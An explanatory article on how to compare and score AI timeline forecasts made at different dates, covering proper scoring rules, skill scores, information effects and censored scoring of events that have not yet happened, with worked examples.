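# Comparing AI Timeline Forecasts Made at Different Dates

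## What is being compared when two forecasts have different dates

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will acquire a stated ability, such as doing any job that a person can do. By 2018 the research project AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). People have made such forecasts for decades, and the information available to them has varied widely. Someone who forecasts in 2026 has seen ten more years of progress than someone who forecast in 2016, so a plain comparison of their errors reflects both their skill and the information they had.

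Two forecasts of roughly the same capability illustrate the difficulty. In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts asked some of them when AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Their median answer was a 50% chance within 50 years, or by about 2066 (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They date its arrival to roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI.

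If such a system does arrive in 2027, the later forecast will have been closer by almost four decades, but that would tell us little about the forecasters. Lifland and colleagues wrote at most 14 months before that arrival, and they had an estimate from the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Forecasters in 2016 could not have had comparable evidence. The 2016 respondents' median answers included a one-in-ten chance of arrival by about 2041 as well as the 2066 date. Arrival in 2027 would surprise them, but they had not ruled it out.

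### Accuracy, judgement and trust

A person who asks which of two forecasts with different dates was better may want to know which was more accurate, meaning which put more probability on what happened. This comparison makes no allowance for the issue date (the date the forecast was made). A planner who relied on a 2016 forecast suffered the consequences of its errors, even if those errors were excusable.

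The same person may instead be asking who showed better judgement given what they knew. The answer depends on each forecaster's information state, meaning everything relevant they could have known on the issue date. A meteorologist who gives a 60 per cent chance of rain a week ahead may have shown more skill than a passer-by who looks up at black clouds and says 95 per cent, even though the passer-by will usually get the better score.

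The question may instead be whose method deserves trust now. A good past record answers this only if the forecaster still uses the same method and it still works. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed his own forecasts from 2025 and traced the ones that were too slow to specific mistakes, including choosing a middle value between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He thinks he had corrected this by the end of 2025. If he is right, his early record understates how reliable his forecasts are now, though outsiders would want later scores to confirm the improvement.

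### What a timeline forecast contains

A complete timeline forecast is a curve that gives, for every future date, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Few people draw the whole curve, and surveys usually collect three points on it, the dates by which a respondent sees a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. AI Impacts asked for these points for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were 15, 40 and 100 years, or about 2031, 2056 and 2116. News reports tend to quote only the middle date, which leaves out the 85-year range between the other two.

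Each respondent gave only three points on a curve, so Grace and colleagues had to guess the shape of the rest before averaging the curves. Their aggregate reached 50 per cent in 2061, the figure that reviews such as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeat. The survey therefore supplies two different "medians", about five years apart. The gap between a median and a mean can be much larger. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports an earlier survey, let respondents choose any year up to 5000. In one group, the median year for an even chance was 2048, while the mean was 2092. A few very late answers can make a mean decades later, and no early answer can shift it as far in the other direction.

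The form of the question matters at least as much. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents when the event would reach a given probability ("by which year?") and the other half how probable it was within a given number of years ("how likely by year X?"). Logically, the two forms should give consistent answers. Yet the first group gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 40 years, while the second gave it 30 per cent over the same period. For the job of AI researcher, the probability within 50 years was 50 per cent with one wording and 10 per cent with the other. A comparison of 2016 and 2026 answers therefore needs matching wording, since a change in wording alone could explain the difference.

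Some curves never reach 100 per cent, because the forecaster thinks the event may not happen at all. Müller and Bostrom provided a box marked "never" for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) split the question in two. The institute first asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert put the likelihood at 80 per cent and, if it happened, the year at 2050, with a three-quarters chance by 2065.

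The 2050 date is conditional, so it is not directly comparable with the 2016 survey's 2056. For the overall probability to reach 50 per cent, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 per cent, and a straight line between the two published points puts that at around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from many people, but it is enough to remove the apparent six-year shift. The forecasts also concern different events. The institute's AGI has to outdo strong professionals only in mainly non-physical occupations, whereas HLMI covers every task.

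### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the two:

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Todd, for example, had put a 7 per cent chance on AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, of the Millennium Prize kind, by December 2027. In Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. If that result stands, his forecast scores (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2; halving it gives the figures used with this formula.)

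The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score on a yes-or-no question is 0. If the September result stands, Todd's forecast scores ln 0.07 = −2.66, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

The Brier and log scores treat confident errors differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 99 per cent, another gives it 99.9 per cent, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the log score is minus infinity. This problem affects old timeline forecasts. In 2016, respondents asked how likely AI was to do an AI researcher's job within ten years gave a median answer of 0 per cent.

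Both scores need a probability for the date in question, but a median forecast gives only the date by which the probability reaches 50%. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. A respondent with that median could have given any probability from zero to just under 50% for a solution by the end of 2026. If AI has indeed solved such a problem, the median was about 28 years too late, and the respondent's Brier score on the 2026 question could be anywhere from 1 down to just above 0.25.

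For an exact date, the log score uses the forecast's probability density, meaning the probability per unit of time, around the date the event occurred. Since July 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus have been estimating when a book written by AI will first become a New York Times best-seller. One snapshot of their combined forecast had a median of March 2029, with a quarter of the probability before late November 2026 and a quarter after March 2034. The 25 per cent of the probability between November 2026 and the median covers 2.3 years, or about 0.11 a year. The 25 per cent between the median and March 2034 covers five years, or 0.05 a year. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the forecast would score ln 0.11 = −2.2 if a book reached the list in 2028, and ln 0.05 = −3.0 if one first did so in 2032. Counting in days instead of years would lower both scores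 by the same amount, so only differences between scores in the same units are meaningful.

### Why a score must be proper

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. Many natural-looking scores fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a forecast of whether a fair die will land on six, using a naive score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome. The table adds the Brier score to the same example.

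| Stated chance of a six | Average naive score (higher is better) | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 17% (the honest answer) | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

Under the naive score a forecaster gains by understating the chance of a six. Under the other two, honesty pays best. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q, the expected score is

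p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. The second term remains however honest and well informed the forecaster is, and it is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. The second term also explains part of the advantage of late forecasters, because evidence usually pushes an event's probability towards 0 or 1 as the event approaches, which shrinks this term without any improvement in judgement.

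Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events they give a 10 per cent probability will occur. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. For example, one who gives every event the long-run average rate will be well calibrated but almost no help in telling which events are more likely.

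### Which score answers which question

For accuracy, the raw Brier or log score is enough, provided that both forecasts concern the same event. Judgement requires a comparison with a benchmark forecast, a reference forecast for the same event that draws only on what people knew on the same issue date. The skill score expresses the result as a share:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / benchmark's score)

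In an invented example, an event happens in 2027. One forecaster gave it a 20 per cent chance in 2016, when the benchmark was 10 per cent. Another gave it 80 per cent in 2026, when the benchmark had also risen to 80 per cent. The later forecast is far more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.04 against 0.64. But the earlier forecaster has a skill score of 1 − 0.64/0.81 = 0.21, while the later one has a skill score of zero because that forecast added nothing to what was generally known.

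Metaculus publishes two scores that differ in much the same way. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, such as 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question, so it does not adjust for what anyone knew. Its Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Forecasters at any one moment have access to roughly the same public evidence, so the Peer score is the better guide to judgement, although inside information also raises it.

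Trusting a method requires more than one resolved event, because a single spectacular hit or miss could be luck. The useful evidence is a forecaster's average skill score over many forecasts, preferably with similar time horizons, together with their calibration.

### The same event, or the same distance ahead

Forecasts issued at different times form two kinds of series. In a fixed-event series, the event stays the same and the horizon, the time between the issue date and the date in question, shrinks. For example, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) records that Metaculus users' median forecast for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, so the expected wait fell from 33 years to eight. The users may have changed in the meantime, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that a change in who is forecasting can by itself change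 an aggregate. To avoid this problem when it repeats a question about AI's impact by 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) who replied in both 2025 and 2026.

In a fixed-horizon series, forecasters always predict the same distance ahead, so the target date moves with each round. In the yearly survey behind the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants predict the coming year, and a new round begins when that year is over. In the 2025 round they forecast scores on five standard tests of AI models, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes. No round has the advantage of a shorter horizon, but some years are harder to predict than others. A forecaster who does well in a year of steady progress may therefore be no more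 skilled than one who does badly in a year with a sudden jump.

The two kinds of series are easy to confuse. "How likely is HLMI within 20 years?" refers to the period up to 2036 in a 2016 survey and up to 2046 in a 2026 survey. If the answer rises from 10 to 30 per cent, respondents have become more optimistic about the next 20 years, but they have not necessarily changed their minds about 2036. The yearly survey that sets one-year questions also collects dates for human-level AI, so a single questionnaire can supply data for both kinds of series, which need to be treated separately.

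There are three kinds of methods for comparing forecasts made at different dates. The first weights each error by when the forecaster held the view, or for how long. The second scores forecasters on milestones instead of the distant event. These are narrower capabilities whose predicted dates have already passed, such as some of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. The third adjusts for information by measuring each forecast against what a competent person could have said on the day it was issued.

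## How much accuracy later information buys

All three kinds of method try to remove the advantage of a later issue date, and doing that well requires some idea of how large the advantage is. Statisticians have proved that better information improves expected accuracy, on the strong assumption that forecasters make perfect use of what they know.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, call forecasters ideal if they state exactly the probability that their information supports. If two ideal forecasters predict the same event, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one has a better, or at worst equal, expected score under any proper scoring rule. Statisticians call such information sets nested. Information from different dates is nested if nothing is forgotten, so that people in 2026 still know everything people knew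 in 2016.

The theorem holds because the better-informed forecaster could ignore the extra knowledge and copy the other forecast, which would earn the same score. Under a proper scoring rule, replacing that copy with an honest forecast cannot make the expected score worse. With the Brier and log scores, the two forecasters have the same expected score only if the extra knowledge never changes the forecast. Ten years of news with no bearing on when AI will reach a capability would give a later forecaster no advantage.

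Holzmann and Eulert prove a parallel result for single-number forecasts such as medians, where ties happen more easily. For example, a forecaster who learns whether AI progress will be steady or erratic might narrow or widen their range around 2040 but keep the median at 2040. This improves the forecast, but comparing medians would show no gain.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening. An early ideal forecaster knows only this and forecasts 0.30, so their expected Brier score, p(1 − p), is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. A later ideal forecaster can also check for a signal, such as a striking laboratory result, that appears a quarter of the time. The event happens in 90 per cent of cases with the signal and 10 per cent of cases without it, so this forecaster says 0.90 or 0.10. The expected score is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 either way. The early forecaster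 made no mistake, so the difference of 0.12 comes entirely from the signal.

A careless later forecaster sees the same signal but says 0.60 when it appears and 0.30 when it doesn't. The penalty is the average squared gap between these figures and the right ones:

0.25 × (0.60 − 0.90)² + 0.75 × (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.0525

| Forecaster | Forecast with the signal | Forecast without it | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
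|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, ideal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| Later, ideal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Later, careless | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.1425 | −0.47 |

The careless forecaster wastes almost half the value of the signal but still scores clearly better than someone who makes no mistakes. Anyone who used raw scores to compare their judgement would wrongly conclude that the careless forecaster's was better.

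Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score splits into three parts:

expected score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty, which is 0.21 in the example, is the expected score of someone who always states the long-run rate. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is unlikely. Miscalibration is the penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the real frequencies. For the careless forecaster, the sum is 0.21 − 0.12 + 0.0525 = 0.1425. Later information makes more discrimination possible but does not by itself improve calibration.

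For ideal forecasters, the improvement in Brier score from new information equals the average squared change in the forecast. In the example, the forecast rises by 0.60 a quarter of the time and falls by 0.20 the rest of the time, so the improvement is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. Some tests on forecast revisions also rely on this relationship.

The gain from later information is also limited. A perfect Brier score is 0, so later information cannot lower the score, on average, by more than the early forecast's expected score. The median respondent in 2016 gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by about 2031. If that forecast was ideal, its expected score was 0.09, which is the most that later information could be expected to lower it. For 2056, which the median respondent gave 50 per cent, the limit is 0.25. A later issue date can therefore help most on the questions about which early forecasters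 were most unsure.

These figures are averages over many cases. In the example, the signal is misleading a tenth of the time, and the later ideal forecaster then gets a worse score than the early one. If the signal appears and the event does not follow, the later forecaster scores 0.81 and the early one scores 0.09.

### Error and distance

In *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, Patton and Timmermann (2011) apply the same logic to a forecaster who predicts one quantity at several horizons. Forecasters have less information at longer horizons, so a rational forecaster's average squared error cannot fall as the horizon grows. The Brier score is a squared error, so the rule covers probability forecasts too.

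The rule holds without further conditions in a fixed-event series. If the target changes with the horizon, the rule also requires the world to stay about equally predictable. Patton and Timmermann's counterexample is the US economy, whose fluctuations became much milder around 1984. A forecaster in 1982 could reasonably have expected a larger error in predicting growth for 1983 than for 1985, although 1985 was two years further off.

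Their test on real forecasts may contain the same effect. They examined the US Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of economic growth and two measures of inflation from 1981 to 2000, made up to five quarters ahead. In their main sample of 79 quarters, none of the three series significantly broke the rule that squared error cannot fall as the horizon lengthens. Consumer price inflation did break it in a larger sample of 89 quarters, which included some quarters with an incomplete set of forecasts. The larger sample had more short-horizon forecasts from the early years, when inflation was volatile, and more long-horizon forecasts from the end of the period. That mismatch could produce a violation even if the quality of the forecasting did not change, although the forecasts for all three series failed other tests of rationality.

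A bad model can also break the rule. Patton and Timmermann describe a quantity that depends heavily on its value two periods earlier and only slightly on its value one period earlier. If a forecaster predicts each future value using only the latest one, the average squared error is 75 per cent of the quantity's variance one period ahead but only 28 per cent two periods ahead, so the forecaster would do better to keep the older forecast than to update it.

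### What forecasting records show

Forecasting websites provide large samples for testing the theory. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav analysed yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and from PredictionBook, a site whose users write and resolve their own questions. The public Metaculus data consisted of about 48,000 snapshots of users' combined forecasts on 557 questions. PredictionBook supplied about 44,000 individual forecasts on 13,356 questions. Metaculus later gave niplav access to 228,872 individual forecasts on 916 questions.

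For each set, niplav measured the correlation between the Brier score and the time left until resolution. A positive correlation means that forecasts made further ahead were less accurate, as the theory predicts.

| What is compared | Metaculus, public data | PredictionBook | Metaculus, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts, whatever the question | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Whole questions, by average score and time from opening to resolution | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
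| Forecasts on the same question | positive | positive | 0.19 on average |

Only the comparison within questions agrees with the theory in all three sets. For PredictionBook, this comparison uses only the 849 questions with at least ten forecasts. Across questions, the Metaculus correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The PredictionBook correlation is small but statistically significant, and it contradicts the theory, since questions that stayed open longer received slightly more accurate forecasts.

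When niplav pooled the full Metaculus data and fitted a straight line, the Brier score rose by about 0.025 for each extra year between forecast and resolution. This probably understates the value of a year's information about a given event, because pooling mixes comparisons within questions, which show a clear effect, with comparisons between questions, which show none. The data also provide little evidence about distant events. In both public datasets, the median forecast was made about four months before resolution and fewer than a quarter were made more than a year before, whereas HLMI forecasts are often about events decades away.

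*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models' forecasts with prediction-market prices and likewise found that the Brier scores of both generally improved as resolution approached. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but closer to resolution the market incorporated breaking news faster and overtook them. The same extra time can therefore improve one forecaster's accuracy more than another's.

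*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) removes much of the variation in subject matter by asking models about the future of a simulated world. Among these questions, those about the more distant future were harder. Nine models also answered questions about the simulation's current state, and all had Brier scores below 0.032 on the yes-or-no ones. This shows that they could read the reports they received, so their errors about the future came mainly from the difficulty of predicting it.

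### Why distant questions can look easy

Long-range and short-range questions often concern events that differ in how common they are, which is enough to distort a comparison of raw scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always states the correct long-run rate can expect a much better Brier score on rare events. The expected score is 0.0475 for events that happen 5 per cent of the time and 0.25 for events that happen half the time.

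Suppose a website's short-range questions have a 50 per cent base rate, and its users know enough to score 0.15 on them. Its long-range questions concern rare events with a 5 per cent base rate, and the users know nothing beyond that rate. Their raw score is about three times better on the long-range questions. But their skill score, which measures improvement over the base rate, is 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.40 on the short-range questions and zero on the long-range ones.

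Even events with the same base rate can differ greatly in how much anyone can find out about them, and models of question difficulty try to correct for this. People also choose what to forecast. Someone may make short-range forecasts about both a country's population and its government, but only predict the population ten years ahead, so the long-range set contains mostly slow, regular processes. niplav suggests that the PredictionBook result is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups removes or reverses a pattern found within each one.

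Staff at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy may have made the same kind of choice. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed 743 forecasts that they had made about their grants and later scored. The average Brier score was 0.217, and accuracy had no clear relationship with the time horizon. Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless. The forecasts also contained little information, so there was little for a longer horizon to reduce. About half the events happened, which made the uncertainty term of the Brier score 0.25, and discrimination lowered the score by only 0.037.

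If selection is the explanation, the effect of distance should be clearest where forecasters have no say in the questions. Prieto reports such a pattern. Accuracy fell with distance in the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers answered questions set by others in a US intelligence forecasting tournament. It fell less on Metaculus, where community members write most of the questions, and it rose on PredictionBook. This is suggestive evidence at best, because there are only three sources and they differ in many other ways.

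For AI, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions on topics such as test scores, computing power and numbers of publications. The log score of the combined forecast when a question closed did not vary with the time left until resolution, even after Prieto adjusted for the type of question. But Prieto was comparing different questions, and niplav also found almost no relationship in that kind of comparison. The horizons compared were mainly less than a year and about two years, and the forecasts only narrowly beat chance overall. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the view that someone forecasting an AI event in 2026 has an advantage over someone who forecast the same event in 2016.

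### Knowing more and forecasting worse

The theorem applies to ideal forecasters, but real ones can misuse what they know. Bröcker shows that miscalibrated forecasters can't be ranked in general, even if one has all the other's information and more. Suppose a later forecaster in the worked example correctly says 0.90 after the signal but, swayed by the excitement of the time, says 0.60 instead of 0.10 without it. The expected Brier score is 0.09 + 0.75 × (0.60 − 0.10)² = 0.2775, which is worse than the early forecaster's 0.21.

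Something like this seems to have happened in the intelligence tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's forecasts beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30 per cent. When the project combined forecasts, it gave more weight to people with better records. AI Impacts thinks this weighting may account for a lot of the success, since individual superforecasters did almost as well.

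According to AI Impacts' accompanying blog post, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate across the four years of the tournament than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead, so their skill outweighed 200 days of additional news. The post warns that this tradeoff may not carry over to other subjects, because information about the weather is useful for only days while information about the climate stays useful for decades. Nobody has measured the tradeoff for AI timelines, where forecasts can be made ten years apart and the later forecaster may have seen several generations of new systems.

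A later forecaster also doesn't always know everything an earlier one knew. A researcher at an AI company in 2016 may have known about unpublished experiments that an outside forecaster in 2026 has never heard of, while the outsider knows how the following decade went. The theorem does not determine which of them should do better, and Bröcker thinks the ranking in such cases probably depends on which scoring rule the judge picks.

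## Scoring a predicted date before the event has happened

The median respondent to the 2016 survey put half of their probability for HLMI after 2056. Anyone comparing such forecasts now has to score them before the event has happened. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients lived past the closing date. In survival analysis, the statistical study of waiting times, such observations are called right-censored. A timeline forecast is censored in the same sense if a judge must score it before the event happens.

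### The censored log score

Survival analysts describe a forecast by its survival probability S(c), which is the probability it gives to the event not having happened by date c. If c is the scoring date and f is the forecast's probability density, the right-censored log score is:

- ln f(t), if the event happened at time t, on or before c
- ln S(c), if the event has not happened by c

Someone who gave a 30 per cent chance of arrival by the scoring date gets ln 0.70 = −0.36 if nothing has happened, and someone who gave 5 per cent gets ln 0.95 = −0.05. Metaculus applies the same rule to a date question when the event falls after the last date the question covers. The site scores the total probability that the forecaster assigned to later dates, as it would for a yes-or-no question.

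The score is proper because it is the ordinary log score applied to a shorter list of outcomes. On the scoring date, a judge can observe either when the event happened or that it hasn't happened yet. All later dates therefore count as a single outcome, "not yet", and S(c) is the probability the forecaster gave it.

Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, set out a short proof. They show that a forecaster who misstates their beliefs loses, on average,

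F(c) × KL(timing before c) + KL(arrival by c)

where F(c) is the true probability that the event happens by c. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log score that a forecaster gives up by stating one distribution when another is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. The forecaster therefore loses by misstating the chance of arrival by c, and also by misstating when the event would come if it came by then.

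The proof assumes that the scoring date is independent of the event. This is true of a date fixed in advance, but may not be true if a reviewer decides to compare forecasts because AI progress has suddenly accelerated, since the same acceleration could bring the event closer.

### Censored versions of the Brier score and the CRPS

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend this idea to other scores. They censor the forecast at the scoring date, as the outcome already is, and then apply a proper score. With the log score, this gives the formula above. With the Brier score, dates before the scoring date get their usual score, and later dates score zero whatever the forecast was.

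They also censor the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast curve with what happened. Let F(s) be the stated probability that the event happens by date s, and let o(s) be 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every date:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − o(s))² ds

The CRPS is in years if time is measured in years, and lower is better. For a forecaster who names one date with certainty, it equals the number of years by which they missed. The CRPS gives some credit for near misses, whereas the log score depends only on the density at the date when the event occurred. The censored version sums only up to the scoring date.

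Much of the paper deals with a harder case, in which patients leave a study at different times and the researchers do not always know when observation would have ended. Jonkers and colleagues average the score over the possible end dates. Timeline forecasts rarely need this, because a judge can score them all on one known date.

The choice of that date can change the ranking. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, study the problem for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, whose flood forecasts run only seven days ahead. They simulated 10,000 products, each with a lifetime made up of three random parts averaging three, two and one months. One forecaster knew the first part of each lifetime and made perfect use of it. Another knew the first two parts but believed that the last part averaged three months instead of one.

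With a six-month cut-off, the forecaster who knew more had the better censored CRPS, 0.38 against 0.44. At 12 months, the same forecaster had the worse score, 0.94 against 0.92. The extra knowledge helped most with products that failed early, while the exaggeration hurt the score mostly later. The ranking of two AI forecasters could reverse in the same way between a comparison in 2026 and one in 2032, so it is safer to fix the scoring dates beforehand or to report scores for several dates.

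Leaving out unresolved cases can favor forecasters who predict events too early. When Taggart and colleagues scored only the products that had failed within four months, a forecaster who habitually predicted failure too early scored better than one whose forecasts were correct.

### Popular survival measures that are not proper

Many standard measures in survival analysis would be poor choices for timeline forecasts. The most common is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs that a forecaster puts in the right order. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a review that found it was the main measure in over 80 per cent of survival studies, and they note that none of its common versions is proper. The C-index also ignores how far off the predicted times are. A forecaster who expected every AI milestone to take twice as long as it did would get a perfect C-index.

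Rindt and colleagues built a false forecast that scored 0.75 on one version of the C-index, where higher is better, while the true forecast scored 0.54. The censored log score ranked them correctly, with −11.0 for the false forecast and −1.4 for the true one.

The survival-CRPS is easier to mistake for a sound measure because it differs from the censored CRPS in only one detail. If the event happens before the scoring date, the survival-CRPS adds squared errors for all later dates, with no cutoff. Probability placed after the scoring date therefore worsens the forecaster's score if the event happens before then, and doesn't improve it otherwise. Rindt and colleagues point out that when the scoring date is fixed, forecasters do best by claiming that the event is certain to happen by then. Used on AI timelines, the survival-CRPS would reward forecasters for moving all their later probability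 forward to the scoring date.

The usual Brier score for medical data has a different weakness, which lies in its weights. It gives extra weight to patients who remain under observation, to make up for those who have left. Rindt and colleagues show that the standard weights can fail if patients' characteristics affect when they leave. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) finds that the weighted score can also favour forecasts that understate the probability of survival when a study ends before everyone has had the event. A judge of timeline forecasts can avoid these weights by using the plain Brier score for dates that have already passed.

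### Splitting the log score at the later issue date

These scores are proper for each forecaster separately, but they don't make forecasts with different issue dates comparable. Suppose one person made a forecast in 2016 and another in 2023, and the event has not happened by 2026. The survival probability in the 2016 forecast is a product:

S(2026) = S(2023) × S(2026, given no event by 2023)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

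ln S(2026) = ln S(2023) + ln S(2026, given no event by 2023)

The term ln S(2023) covers the years before the later forecast existed. It can only be zero or negative, and the later forecaster's score has no such term, because by 2023 everyone knew that the event had not yet happened. Only the conditional term covers years that both people had to forecast. If the event happens at some time t after 2023, the conditional score is ln f(t) − ln S(2023).

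The log score splits this cleanly because it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) cites proofs that, among smooth proper scores for continuous quantities such as dates, only the log score and its rescaled versions depend solely on that probability.

Dropping ln S(2023) gives no one a reason to misstate their views about later years. Holzmann and Klar (2016) prove in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that a proper score remains proper when a judge rescales each forecast to a chosen range of outcomes, here all dates after 2023, and scores it only within that range. However, the score no longer tests the total probability the forecaster gave to that range. For the 2016 forecast, that total is S(2023), which a judge can still compare with what other people said in 2016.

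### A worked example with 40-year and 24-year medians

Suppose that both forecasters believe in a constant yearly risk, meaning that the event is equally likely to arrive in any year if it has not arrived before. The 2016 forecaster has a median of 40 years, like the median respondent to that year's survey, and the 2023 forecaster has a median of 24 years. These medians imply yearly chances of about 1.7 and 2.8 per cent. Under constant risk, the log survival probability is

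ln S = −0.693 × (years elapsed / median)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. By 2026, ten years have passed for one forecaster and three for the other.

| What the judge scores | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No event by 2026, counted from each issue date | −0.173 | −0.087 |
| No event by 2026, given none by 2023 | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Event in 2030, given none by 2023 | −4.18 | −3.75 |

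The 2023 forecast has the better raw score, but the 2016 forecast scores better over the shared window from 2023 to 2026. The remaining −0.121 of the 2016 forecast's raw score comes from seven years that the 2023 forecaster did not have to predict.

The raw comparison is unfair. If someone in 2023 had copied the 2016 forecast and adjusted it only for the fact that the event had not yet happened, their raw score would be −0.052, compared with −0.173 for the original forecaster. The two conditional scores would be equal, as they should be.

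The same reversal occurs with the Brier score, where lower is better. The earlier forecaster's chance of arrival by 2026 was 15.9 per cent as of 2016, which scores 0.025. Conditional on no arrival by 2023, that chance falls to 5.1 per cent, which scores 0.003. The later forecaster gave 8.3 per cent, which scores 0.007.

The CRPS needs more care because it does not split into a sum. To compare the forecasts over 2023 to 2026, a judge has to condition the 2016 forecast on survival to 2023 before calculating anything, which gives it a score of 0.003 years against 0.007 for the later one. Without that step, adding up the squared errors for those years gives the 2016 forecast 0.057, because its curve had already reached 11 per cent when the period began. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) makes the general point that a CRPS restricted to an interval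 still depends on probability outside it.

### How much a wait without the event can tell

Until the event happens, the forecaster who gave it the least probability of happening by the scoring date has the best score. A forecaster who gave it zero probability would have a perfect score until it happened, when their score would fall to minus infinity. In the example, the 2016 forecaster's lead in the shared window grows by about 0.012 for each year without the event, whether or not they had good reasons to expect a long wait.

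This does not contradict the proof that the score is proper, which concerns averages over everything that might have happened. Suppose that the 2023 forecaster has the yearly risk exactly right. There is still a 91.7 per cent chance that nothing happens by 2026, in which case they trail by 0.035. In the other 8.3 per cent of cases, they lead by about 0.494. Their average advantage is

0.083 × 0.494 − 0.917 × 0.035 = 0.009

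The forecaster who is right therefore comes out slightly ahead on average, but trails more than nine times out of ten.

Three years without the event only slightly favour the 2016 forecast. Its lead of 0.035 in log score means that it made the wait about 3.5 per cent more likely than the 2023 forecast did. A reader who considered only these two forecasts, and at first thought them equally likely to be right, should now give the earlier one a probability of only 50.9 per cent. An event in 2030 would favour the later forecast by a factor of about 1.5. On these assumptions, the later forecast would score higher if the event came before about 2067.

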